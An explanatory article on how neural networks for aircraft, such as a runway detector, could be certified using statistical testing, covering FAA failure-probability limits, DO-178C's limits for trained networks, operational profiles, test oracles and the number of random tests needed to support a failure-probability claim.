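# Statistical testing and failure probabilities in the certification of neural networks for aircraft

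## What certification asks of a neural network on an aircraft

Certification is the process by which an aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union, decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to enter service. The manufacturer supplies the safety argument and the evidence, and the authority accepts them or asks for more. Authorities approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, as Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011).

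A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Aircraft makers would like to use such networks to interpret camera images, for instance to find a runway or read the signs beside it. Established methods of assuring aircraft software depend on people being able to read a program and say what each part is for, which nobody can do with a large network. One proposed substitute is statistical testing. Engineers run the network on many cases drawn at random from the conditions it will meet in service, count its mistakes, and use the count to estimate how often it will fail. The estimate's usefulness to a certification authority depends on what the authority requires, which for much of an aircraft's equipment includes a probability of failure.

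### How rare a failure must be

For large aeroplanes in the United States, the governing rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. To comply, engineers first list the aircraft's *failure conditions*, which are states such as a loss of braking or a wrong altitude on the pilots' displays, together with their effects on the aircraft and the people in it. They then rank each condition by the harm it could do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply with the rule, has five severity classes, and all but the mildest have a limit on how often such a condition may occur.

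| Class | Typical effect | Allowed frequency in words | Average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
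| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The probability is an average. Engineers predict how many times the condition will occur over the life of every aircraft of the type, and divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. One occurrence in 10⁹ hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Because the limits are phrased as "on the order of" a value, a calculated probability of up to twice the limit could be accepted for a major condition, and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one.

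The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. This set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes combined. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check this limit proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby describes a second way to reach the same number. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each has ten systems with ten catastrophic conditions per system, and none of these should ever occur in the life of the fleet, each condition is allowed about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Both derivations rely on a rough guess of a hundred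 conditions per aircraft, and recent aircraft types have fleets of thousands rather than the hundred assumed in the second. The FAA has kept the figure anyway because it considers the safety achieved in service, under the numerical limits and the other rules combined, to be acceptable still.

Apart from narrow exceptions, the rules also forbid any single failure from leading to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA intends the probability figures only for hazards that can be controlled statistically.

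That description best fits parts that break. A pump wears out or a connector corrodes, and records from thousands of them give a failure rate. A design mistake is different because every copy of the product has it from the first day. In a simple device, engineers can look for such mistakes by testing every state the device can be in. A complex device has too many states for that, so the FAA instead accepts *development assurance*, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible effect on the aircraft, the more rigorous this work has to be. The letters in the table are the *development assurance levels* that grade this rigour, from A, the strictest, down to E.

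A network's level depends on how it is used, so one network can have several. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel imagine a network that reads airport signs from a camera while the aircraft taxis. If it only reads the signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, level D is enough. If it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, with the pilot able to override it, they propose level C. If the aircraft uses the network's readings to taxi itself, the network needs level B or A.

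### The route for ordinary software

DO-178C, a standard from the American standards body RTCA, sets out what each level requires of programmers. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, traces the series back to 1982; a committee finished the present edition in 2011. Using the standard is voluntary in principle. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), it is one acceptable means of compliance, but an applicant who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the software's level. In the previous edition, DO-178B, Rushby counts 66 objectives at level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D; level E has none.

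Suppose a warning must sound if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers write this as a high-level requirement, then refine it into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, such as which sensor supplies the height, how often to read it, and which switches show that the gear is down. A programmer then writes the code. At the stricter levels, engineers must be able to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, and each requirement forward to code and tests. This *traceability* lets a reviewer find requirements that were never implemented and code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

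The tests come from the requirements too. Some use normal inputs and others use abnormal ones, such as a height reading that makes no sense. Engineers then check *coverage* by confirming that every requirement has a test and by recording which parts of the code run during the tests. Code that does not run points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that should not be there. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), DO-178C made explicit a rule that FAA engineers were already enforcing: a test counts towards code coverage only if it traces to a requirement. Engineers therefore may not write tests just to make unexecuted code run.

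At level A the coverage criterion is *modified condition/decision coverage*. For the gear warning, the tests must show that the height and the position of the gear can each change the outcome on their own. In Rushby's view, the criterion not only makes testing thorough but also forces engineers to write detailed requirements, because tests written from the requirements will reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. It also exposes code that no input seems able to reach.

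None of this work produces a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote the standard's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". (They also reject most statistical claims about software, which others dispute.) Rushby finds this puzzling. A catastrophic condition has to be a hundred times rarer than a hazardous one, yet the old standard required just one more objective at level A than at level B, with more of the work done by people outside the development team. He asks how extra evidence that a program is correct makes its failures rarer. The answer he favours is that it raises the probability that the program is *perfect*, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. We may doubt that a given level A program is perfect and still think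 it more likely to be perfect than a level B one.

### Where a trained network departs from it

A neural network is a long calculation. An image enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies them by other numbers, the *weights*, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer, which does much the same. The last layer produces the answer, for example the corners of a runway in the image and a confidence score. During training, a learning algorithm runs the network on images in which people have already marked the runway, and gradually adjusts the weights, often millions of them, to reduce the error. The developers then freeze the weights, so that the network stops learning and always gives the same answer for the same image, and move it to the aircraft's computer. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*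 (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) excludes networks that keep learning in service, because the aircraft would then be flying with a model that nobody had verified.

With a neural network, engineers first lose traceability, the ability to link each part of the code to a requirement. An engineer can name the requirement behind the number 500 in the gear-warning code, but there is no such requirement for a single weight in a runway detector. The learning algorithm set that weight together with all the others to reduce the error on the training images, and which weights matter changes from one image to the next. Durand and colleagues conclude that one would have to trace the training data to the requirements instead, which moves the problem from the code to tens of thousands of images.

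Code coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it no longer serves its purpose. The program that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, with few branches. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites a finding that one randomly chosen test input exercised all of the code. A runway detector could therefore meet the criterion with a single photograph taken at noon, without being tested at dusk. The by-products that Rushby values are lost too. With so few branches, covering the code does not force anyone to write detailed requirements, and a strange response to a rare image does not show up as a line that the tests never ran.

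In that 2022 paper they do find a way to meet the standard for undemanding uses. They treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements, from which a programmer writes the code. The standard's objectives for low-level requirements apply only from level C upwards, so the missing traceability is not a problem at level D. They consider it impossible to verify all the behaviour that results from a large network's weights, which DO-178C would require if the weights were instead declared a data file, like a configuration table. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) also finds that the current standards for systems, hardware and software do not apply directly to machine learning, because data specify the behaviour, the models are uncertain, and inspecting a model from inside reveals little. Authorities have begun to write separate guidance for machine learning.

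The imaginary sign reader is required to have an average detection precision above 95 per cent. The figure is arbitrary, but setting any threshold below 100 per cent means expecting some mistakes. It is then useful to know how often they happen, and DO-178C does not supply that number.

### A runway detector and three jobs of testing

Durand and colleagues examine a landing aid developed by Xwing, a company building autonomous cargo aircraft. A network finds the runway in each camera image. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's corners, tracks the corners from frame to frame and checks for implausible jumps. Satellite navigation and the radio-based instrument landing system provide separate guidance. In the paper's illustrative hazard analysis, "runway not detected" is a major failure condition. That makes it level C, one level above the limit of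 the level D workaround, with a required probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. If an approach lasted an hour, this would be ten times the FAA's ceiling for major conditions. However, the FAA's ceiling is set per flight hour, and converting between the two units requires a separate argument.

A simpler detector makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that a camera and a frozen network must find the runway on every landing approach, and that an invented requirement allows at most one missed runway per 1,000 approaches. Each approach is one *demand*, a single use that counts as one trial. The detector's *failure probability* is the chance that it misses the runway on an approach drawn at random from those it will meet in service, and it must be 10⁻³ or lower. Nobody would know this in practice, but suppose also that the detector behaves as follows over a million approaches.

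| Condition | Approaches | Chance of a miss | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 900,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 |
| Haze | 90,000 | 1 in 150 | 600 |
| Snow on the runway | 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 1,190 |

Testing can do three jobs here. One is to find any failure at all, which takes a tester about twenty tries in snow, the best place to look. Tools called *formal verifiers* do this job mathematically. They try to prove that no small change to an input can make the network's answer wrong, and they produce a counterexample where the proof fails. Durand and colleagues consider such verifiers too slow for networks of realistic size.

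Another job is to find the failure that will occur most often in service. That means looking in haze, because haze is nine times as common as snow, though a miss on any given approach is much less likely in haze. *Adaptive stress testing* is a method for this job that trains a search program to steer a simulation towards probable failures.

The remaining task is to estimate the failure probability. It is 1,190 in a million, or 1.19 × 10⁻³, so the detector narrowly fails its requirement. Eliminating all the haze misses would reduce the total to 590 in a million, and eliminating all the snow misses instead would reduce it to 690. Developers will want to know about both kinds of failure, but the requirement limits the total probability, which can't be determined from a list of failures, however long.

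Which of these purposes the results can serve depends on how the testers choose their cases. In *random testing*, they draw approaches at random, in the proportions expected in service. A thousand such approaches would produce one or two misses on average, and that count is direct evidence of whether the detector meets the requirement. But random testing is a slow way to learn about snow, because only about ten of the thousand approaches would include it, while about 900 would be in clear daylight, where the detector hardly ever errs.

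In *directed testing*, the testers pick cases where they expect failure or hope to learn something. A thousand approaches in snow would produce about fifty misses, which would be useful to the developers, but five per cent is about forty times too high as an estimate of the failure probability. Directed testing can also make the estimate too low. A thousand tests in clear daylight would show no misses nine times out of ten. Directed results can support an estimate only if the testers know how far their mix of cases departed from the true proportions and weight the results to correct for it, as Durand and colleagues recommend for rare corner cases.

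DO-178C calls for directed tests, which engineers choose by reading the requirements. This makes sense for ordinary software because errors gather at the limits of parameter ranges, as Daniels and Tudor point out, so a few tests on either side of a limit find a large share of them. In the gear warning, the limit is 500 feet, which is written in the code. The runway detector also has limits, somewhere between thin and thick haze, but they aren't written in its code.

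## Defining a failure and the conditions the tests are drawn from

Before the first random test of the runway detector, engineers have to define a miss and a trial, choose how to judge each result, and work out how often each kind of approach occurs. A mistake in any of these can make a detector that fails its requirement appear to pass, and further tests of the same kind will not reveal the mistake.

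### Failures and demands

The simplest failure is a *false negative*, in which a runway is in view and the network does not report it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses this definition for a runway detector tested on images from a flight simulator, so a detection in slightly the wrong place counts as a success. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition. Its network draws a box around the runway, and the box must contain the whole runway with a set margin of pixels on each side. A second stage looks for the runway's four corners inside the box, and a third uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from them. A box that is slightly too large may do no harm, but one that cuts off a corner can make the calculated position wrong. Engineers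 could instead define a failure as a position error above some limit. This is closer to what endangers the aircraft, but the result then depends on all three stages, not just the network that draws the box.

A network can also report a runway where there is none, for example on a stretch of motorway. Counting only missed runways leaves these errors out. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) recommends a separate limit for each kind of error, both overall and in particular conditions such as poor light.

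For collision avoidance, researchers often define failure by what happens to the aircraft. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) defines it as a near mid-air collision, where two aircraft come within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally of each other. A camera may lose sight of the other aircraft for several images without causing a near collision. All 1,000 simulated encounters in the study would end in a near collision if neither aircraft manoeuvred, so the measured failure rate is per dangerous encounter and is much higher than the rate per flight.

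The choice of demand, or trial, matters just as much. Cappi and colleagues' landing approach begins three nautical miles out. At 140 knots it lasts about 75 seconds, and a camera taking ten images a second would record 750. Suppose the network misses the runway in one image out of 1,000, independently each time. If a single missed image counts as a failed approach, 53 per cent of approaches fail. If a failure requires three seconds of unbroken misses, practically none fail. Neither figure would hold in reality, because successive images are nearly identical and misses come in runs. Engineers who test whole approaches don't need to convert a failure rate per image into one per approach, but they still have to decide how long a miss must last to count as a failure.

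Whole approaches also suit the usual statistical model. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes it as a Bernoulli process, in which every demand has the same chance of failure, independently of the others. If the weather is also drawn at random, every approach has the same chance of failure before its weather is known, even though the runway detector is 500 times as likely to miss the runway in snow as in clear daylight.

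### The test oracle and its mistakes

A *test oracle* is the means of deciding whether an output is correct. For a runway detector, it consists of a label, which gives the true position of the runway in the image, and a rule for comparing the network's answer with the label. In simulated images, the label can be computed from where the software placed the runway. Cappi and colleagues project the four corners into each image automatically. In real footage, people have to mark the corners, and part of the cockpit may hide one. People may also disagree about whether a runway is visible through haze. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has one true oracle, because engineers may have different ideas of correct behaviour.

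The effect of a faulty oracle is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the true failure probability, *m* the share of real failures that the oracle passes, and *f* the share of correct outputs that it marks as failures. The failure rate that the testers see is

*q* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The example detector has *p* = 1.19 × 10⁻³, slightly above its limit of 10⁻³. If the oracle misses a fifth of the failures and makes no other mistakes, the apparent rate falls to 0.95 × 10⁻³ and the detector passes. If the oracle instead detects every failure but marks one in 1,000 correct outputs as a failure, the apparent rate nearly doubles, to 2.19 × 10⁻³.

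False alarms are easier to find than overlooked failures. A few thousand tests produce only a handful of reported failures, so someone can look at each, but overlooked failures are hidden among thousands of passes. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) describes *mutation testing* as the established way to measure how often an oracle overlooks failures. Testers plant faults in a program and count how many the oracle misses. For the runway detector, they could delete or shift some of the boxes that the network has drawn. The worst case is an oracle that takes its expected answer from the system under test. A labelling team would accidentally build one if it started from the detector's own boxes to save time, because a runway that the detector missed might then never be labelled.

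### From a design domain to an operational profile

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is allowed to work. Cappi and colleagues define theirs by the position and attitude of the aircraft.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
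| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

They add that the runway must have standard threshold stripes and be fully visible, and that the aircraft may be in the approach path of only one runway. They also restricted the domain to clear daylight, because the tool that made their images, Google Earth Studio, could not render bad weather or realistic nights. (They have since added a flight simulator that can render different weather and light.)

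Narrowing the domain can greatly lower a failure probability. Restricting the example detector to clear daylight would reduce its failure probability from 1.19 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, well within the requirement. But the aircraft would then need a reliable way to recognise haze and snow and switch the detector off, and it would have no detector on one approach in ten.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) checked the training images of LARD, the public runway dataset that Cappi and colleagues helped to create, against the geometric limits and found that only 7,868 of 12,212, about 64 per cent, lay inside them. The next version, *LARD 2.0* (2026), labels each runway as inside the domain or in an extended one.

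An *operational profile* takes the conditions listed in a design domain and adds how often each occurs. Random testing cannot start without one. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible sources of these frequencies. Engineers should use records of real operations if they have them, or else data from a representative simulation. Failing that, they can assume a distribution, such as a bell curve, on physical grounds, or turn to experts and existing standards. If none of these is available, they mark the parameter as undefined and investigate further. In every case they record where the distribution came from.

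Collision avoidance has the best records. According to the survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), researchers have extracted encounters between aircraft from radar tracks since the 1980s. They fit one statistical model of how an encounter begins and another of how it develops from moment to moment, then use both to generate as many realistic encounters as they like. New types of aircraft may have too few records for this. The runway study in *Bayesian Safety Validation* assumed its profile instead of fitting it to records. It used a narrow bell curve around the usual three-degree glide path, gave more weight to short distances, and suggested that historical flight data could improve the profile.

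### Giving probabilities to conditions that depend on each other

The example detector's profile covers only three kinds of weather, so it fits in a short table. A realistic profile includes season, time of day, temperature, snowfall, visibility and many other conditions, most of which depend on one another. The usual tool is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each condition has a table of its probabilities for every combination of the conditions that influence it. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, considers such tables impossible to maintain for a whole design domain, because splitting "haze" into thin and thick would mean rewriting the table of every condition that depends on haze.

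Wiesbrock's method requires less from the engineer. For each condition, the engineer enters only its overall frequency, such as how often it snows in a year regardless of temperature, which a weather service can supply. The engineer then briefly describes each dependency, and an algorithm works out the full network.

Suppose it snows on 1 per cent of approaches and is freezing on 20 per cent. If the two were independent, 0.2 per cent of approaches would have both, and 0.8 per cent would have snow in warm weather. The engineer adds the rule that snow falls only when it is freezing. The algorithm keeps both totals but assigns all the snow to freezing approaches, which raises the share with both from 0.2 to 1 per cent.

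Other dependencies are looser. Temperature, for example, tends to follow a curve over the day, low at night and high in the afternoon. For these, the algorithm searches for the joint distribution that lies as close to the curve as possible while preserving the overall frequencies of both variables. A noise setting then spreads the probability around the curve, so that fog can occasionally appear under a high sun, without changing those frequencies.

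A program draws a test case by working through the network from causes to effects, choosing, for example, winter, then frost, then snow. It then picks an exact value within each chosen class, with all values equally likely, and a simulator turns the description into a scene. This works best if the detector's failure rate is about the same throughout a class, which Wiesbrock calls the *uniformity hypothesis*. The class "haze" violates it if thin haze is harmless and thick haze hides the runway. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly achieve uniformity systematically, and advises them to make the classes as fine as they can.

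The worked example is a railway line with signals, crossings and weather. Many of its frequencies are placeholders, and a detailed trial on a real AI system is still to come. An earlier paper on which the approach builds, *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024), provides better evidence that it helps. It reports tests of a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, for which the developer had measured an accuracy of about 95.5 per cent. Test images spread evenly over all combinations of attributes gave a clearly different figure. Images chosen to match the overall frequency of each attribute gave a much closer one, and modelling the dependencies between attributes improved the match further. Frequencies estimated from public statistics and the researchers' own experience worked about as well as the dataset's true frequencies.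 But all the test images came from the network's training data, so the experiment shows that a good profile can reproduce the developer's figure but doesn't show that the network would be as accurate in the street.

### Reweighting tests that already exist

Engineers often have a large set of test results before anyone has written a profile. Wiesbrock shows with an example why their overall accuracy can mislead. A classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7 per cent. Either tester could have found this figure by calculating the accuracy for cats and dogs separately and weighting the two results by these proportions.

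The same method works for the runway detector. Suppose that earlier testing concentrated on bad weather.

| Condition | Tests | Misses | Miss rate | Share in service | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Haze | 300 | 2 | 0.0067 | 0.09 | 0.0006 |
| Snow | 300 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| All | 1,000 | 17 | 0.017 | 1 | 0.0011 |

The raw rate of 1.7 per cent is about fourteen times too high, while the weighted estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻³ is close to the truth. In effect, each daylight test counts 2.25 times (its share in service divided by its share of the tests), and each snow test counts one-thirtieth. (Testers who create such an imbalance on purpose are using importance sampling.)

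Reweighting cannot account for a condition in the profile that nobody has tested, because there is no result to weight. Having too few tests is almost as bad. The failure rate of zero for clear daylight comes from only 400 approaches, but daylight makes up nine-tenths of service. Wiesbrock and Großmann guard against this by never entering a rate below 1/(*n* + 1) for a class with *n* tests. With 1/401 for daylight, the estimate triples to 3.3 × 10⁻³, and nearly all of the increase comes from the shortage of tests in the easiest condition.

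### Coverage and proportions

EASA expects test data to be both *complete*, covering the whole design domain, and *representative*, following the right distribution. Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, examined how representative the data were for two experimental collision avoidance systems based on neural networks. One system issues commands to climb or descend, and the other issues commands to turn. The 1.97 million rows of data came from earlier simulations and had not been designed to be representative. The researchers chose a target distribution for each parameter, divided its range into bins (usually 100) and compared the share of data in each bin with the target share.

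The study first used the chi-squared test, which checks whether data could have come from a given distribution. With so much data, the test detects differences too small to matter, and it rejected even a parameter that matched its target almost perfectly. The study therefore used two measures of how large the difference is. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* adds up *P* log(*P*/*Q*) over the bins, where *P* is the target share and *Q* the observed share. It reacts strongly to bins that should contain data but are empty. *Cramér's V* is found by dividing the chi-squared statistic by the number of data points and taking the square root. Both measures are zero for a perfect match. The study rates a divergence below 0.05 or a V below 0.1 as excellent, and a divergence of 0.5 or a V of 0.4 as a fail.

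| Parameter | Target | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Climb or descend* | | | | |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| *Turn* | | | | |
| Distance to other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
| Bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
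| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
| Other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

The data cover almost 90 per cent of the bins for relative altitude, but in different proportions from the target. Most of the data lie within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target spreads out to 2,800 feet. This mismatch may not be a fault in the data, because the targets came from expert judgement and the researchers admit that real encounters also concentrate near small altitude differences. The researchers also compare only one parameter at a time, so a dataset could pass with the right amounts of haze and low sun even if the two never occur together.

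Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) examine combinations of conditions in a companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*. They divided the situations of the climb-or-descend system into 192,000 combinations of altitude, vertical speed and time, and removed those they judged unable to lead to a collision. With ten seconds left, for example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute cannot come dangerously close to one more than about 630 feet above or below it. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the existing data covered 2.62 per cent. They also removed cases in which the aircraft were already moving apart, which is harder to justify, since a faulty network might order an aircraft to turn back towards the other.

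Even full coverage would give little information about the failure probability, because a combination counts as covered after a single test, whether or not the network gave the right answer, and a common combination counts no more than a rare one.

### What a wrong profile costs

Testers can reweight a test set that has the wrong proportions, but if the profile itself is wrong, they will reweight to the wrong target. The possible error in the failure probability depends on the *total variation distance* between the assumed and true profiles, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each condition. *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (2020) states that this distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions can give to any event. A failure is an event, so the error can be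 as large as the distance, but no larger.

Suppose that snow occurs on 2 per cent of approaches instead of 1 per cent, and that clear daylight is less common by the same amount. The distance between the two profiles is 0.01, ten times the permitted failure probability. The failure probability rises by less than that, from 1.19 × 10⁻³ to 1.69 × 10⁻³, because even in snow the detector finds the runway 19 times out of 20. The error reaches the full 0.01 if the missing 1 per cent is a condition in which the detector always fails, such as an unusual type of runway lighting that nobody put on the list. The true failure probability is then more than ten times the limit, however many tests the engineers ran with the old profile.

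By this standard, the ratings in the collision avoidance study are lenient. If a parameter has two equally likely bins and the data fill them 54 to 46, Cramér's V is 0.08 and the divergence is about 0.003. Both values are rated excellent, but the total variation distance is 0.04. Stefani and colleagues describe their thresholds as engineering guidance and want tighter ones for parameters that matter more to safety. For a target of 10⁻³, the thresholds would have to be much tighter.

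Flight records reduce the uncertainty only slowly. A thousand recorded approaches would include about ten in snow, but four or sixteen would not be unusual. Four would give a calculated failure probability of 0.9 × 10⁻³ and sixteen would give 1.5 × 10⁻³, even if the engineers knew the exact miss rate in each kind of weather. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) expresses doubt that anyone can know a program's exact profile before its release.

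One defence is to require good performance under more than one profile. European rules for automatic landing, in EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2*, already require this. Applicants must show that the aircraft is unlikely to touch down outside set limits when conditions such as wind follow their expected distribution, and also when one of them is at its most critical value while the others vary as expected. Another defence is to keep measuring after the system enters service. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes monitoring how often each class of input occurs, recalculating the risk when the frequencies change, and running more tests if the risk has risen. Engineers can recalculate the risk without repeating any tests if they have kept separate results for each class, such as daylight, haze and snow.

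### Simulated images and real flights

Few developers can fly thousands of approaches in snow, so much of the testing uses simulated images. These differ from what the network sees in service, even if each kind of weather appears with the right frequency. The same bound applies in principle, so the error is at most the distance between the distributions of simulated and real images plus the distance between the profiles, but this bound is useless in practice. *Product testing with single-copy measurements* (2025) explains that total variation distance also measures how well an ideal judge could tell two sources apart. If anyone can reliably distinguish a rendered runway from a photograph, the distance between simulated and real images is close to its maximum of 1.

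The detector may nevertheless perform equally well on both, but engineers have to check this directly. Cappi and colleagues left the comparison for their own images to future work. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) offers a method from robotics based on *prediction-powered inference*. The researchers simulate many situations, choose some of them at random and repeat those in the real world. They then correct the simulated average by the average difference between the real and simulated results for the repeated situations. The choice must be random because test flights made only in good weather, for example, would not show how well the simulator renders snow.

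The correction is very coarse when failures are rare. Suppose that 20,000 simulated approaches produce 16 misses, a rate of 0.8 × 10⁻³, and that the engineers fly 500 of them. If the detector misses one runway in flight that it found in the simulator, and the other 499 results agree, the correction is 1/500 and the estimate rises to 2.8 × 10⁻³. If all 500 agree, the simulator could still be wrong on one approach in 200, because at that rate 500 flights would show no disagreement about 8 per cent of the time.

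Engineers can learn more from each flight by comparing it with the simulation on a measurement, such as how many pixels separate the detected corners from the true ones, instead of on a hit or a miss. Every flight then provides information about the simulator, including the great majority in which the detector finds the runway. EASA's landing rules do not rule this out, because they accept either statistical or deterministic flight tests as validation of a simulation. But the engineers would have to show that a simulator that reproduces ordinary errors of a few pixels also reproduces the rare complete misses.

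## How many random tests a failure claim needs

Once the engineers have a profile, a definition of a miss and an oracle, they can draw approaches at random and count the misses. Suppose they want to claim that the runway detector's failure probability is at most 10⁻³. The number of approaches they need depends on how sure they want to be and how many misses occur.

### Tests without a failure

Let *p* be the detector's failure probability, so that it finds the runway on any one approach with probability 1 − *p*. Under the Bernoulli model, which some engineers reject for software, approaches are independent and the probabilities multiply. The chance of *n* approaches in a row without a miss is

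(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A detector exactly at the limit, with *p* = 10⁻³, gets through 100 approaches without a miss 90 per cent of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that a detector meets the limit. It gets through 1,000 about 37 per cent of the time, and through 2,995 slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. A worse detector succeeds less often. If engineers accept a detector only after 2,995 approaches without a miss, an inadequate one therefore has less than a 5 per cent chance of being accepted, which is what it means to claim *p* ≤ 10⁻³ with 95 per cent confidence.

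For any limit *p*₀ and any tolerated error rate *α*, the engineers need (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ ≤ *α*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln *α* / ln(1 − *p*₀).

With *p*₀ = 10⁻³, this is 2,995 approaches at 95 per cent confidence and 4,603 at 99 per cent. When *p*₀ is small, ln(1 − *p*₀) is almost equal to −*p*₀, so the two counts are roughly 3/*p*₀ and 4.6/*p*₀. The formula depends only on *p*₀ and the confidence level, so a larger network does not need more tests.

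The 5 per cent describes the test procedure rather than the detector. Zakrzewski, in the patent application *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (2004), explains that if the true failure probability were above the limit, a run without failures would have had less than the stated chance of occurring. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that *p* is below the limit, although Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe confidence in nearly those words. That claim needs a Bayesian calculation, which gives almost the same number of tests if every value of *p* is assumed to be equally likely beforehand.

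The failure-free rule often rejects detectors that meet the requirement. A detector with half the permitted failure probability would pass only 22 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of it would still fail one test in four. The example detector, whose failure probability of 1.19 × 10⁻³ is too high, would rightly pass only 3 per cent of the time.

### Tests with some failures

A miss does not make the results useless, but it raises the bound. If *k* misses occur in *n* approaches, the exact upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer misses has fallen to *α*:

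Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = *α*, summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *k*.

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* approaches out of *n*. With no misses, only the first term remains and the equation becomes the failure-free rule. One miss in 2,995 approaches gives a 95 per cent bound of about 1.6 × 10⁻³, which is over the limit of 10⁻³. With one miss, the engineers need about 4,740 approaches to support that limit.

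The table lists the counts for a limit of 10⁻³, rounded to the nearest ten where the plan allows misses. The last two columns show the chance that a good detector passes the 95 per cent test.

| Misses allowed | Approaches, 95% | Approaches, 99% | Passes if *p* = 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Passes if *p* = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 6,640 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 8,400 | 39% | 97% |
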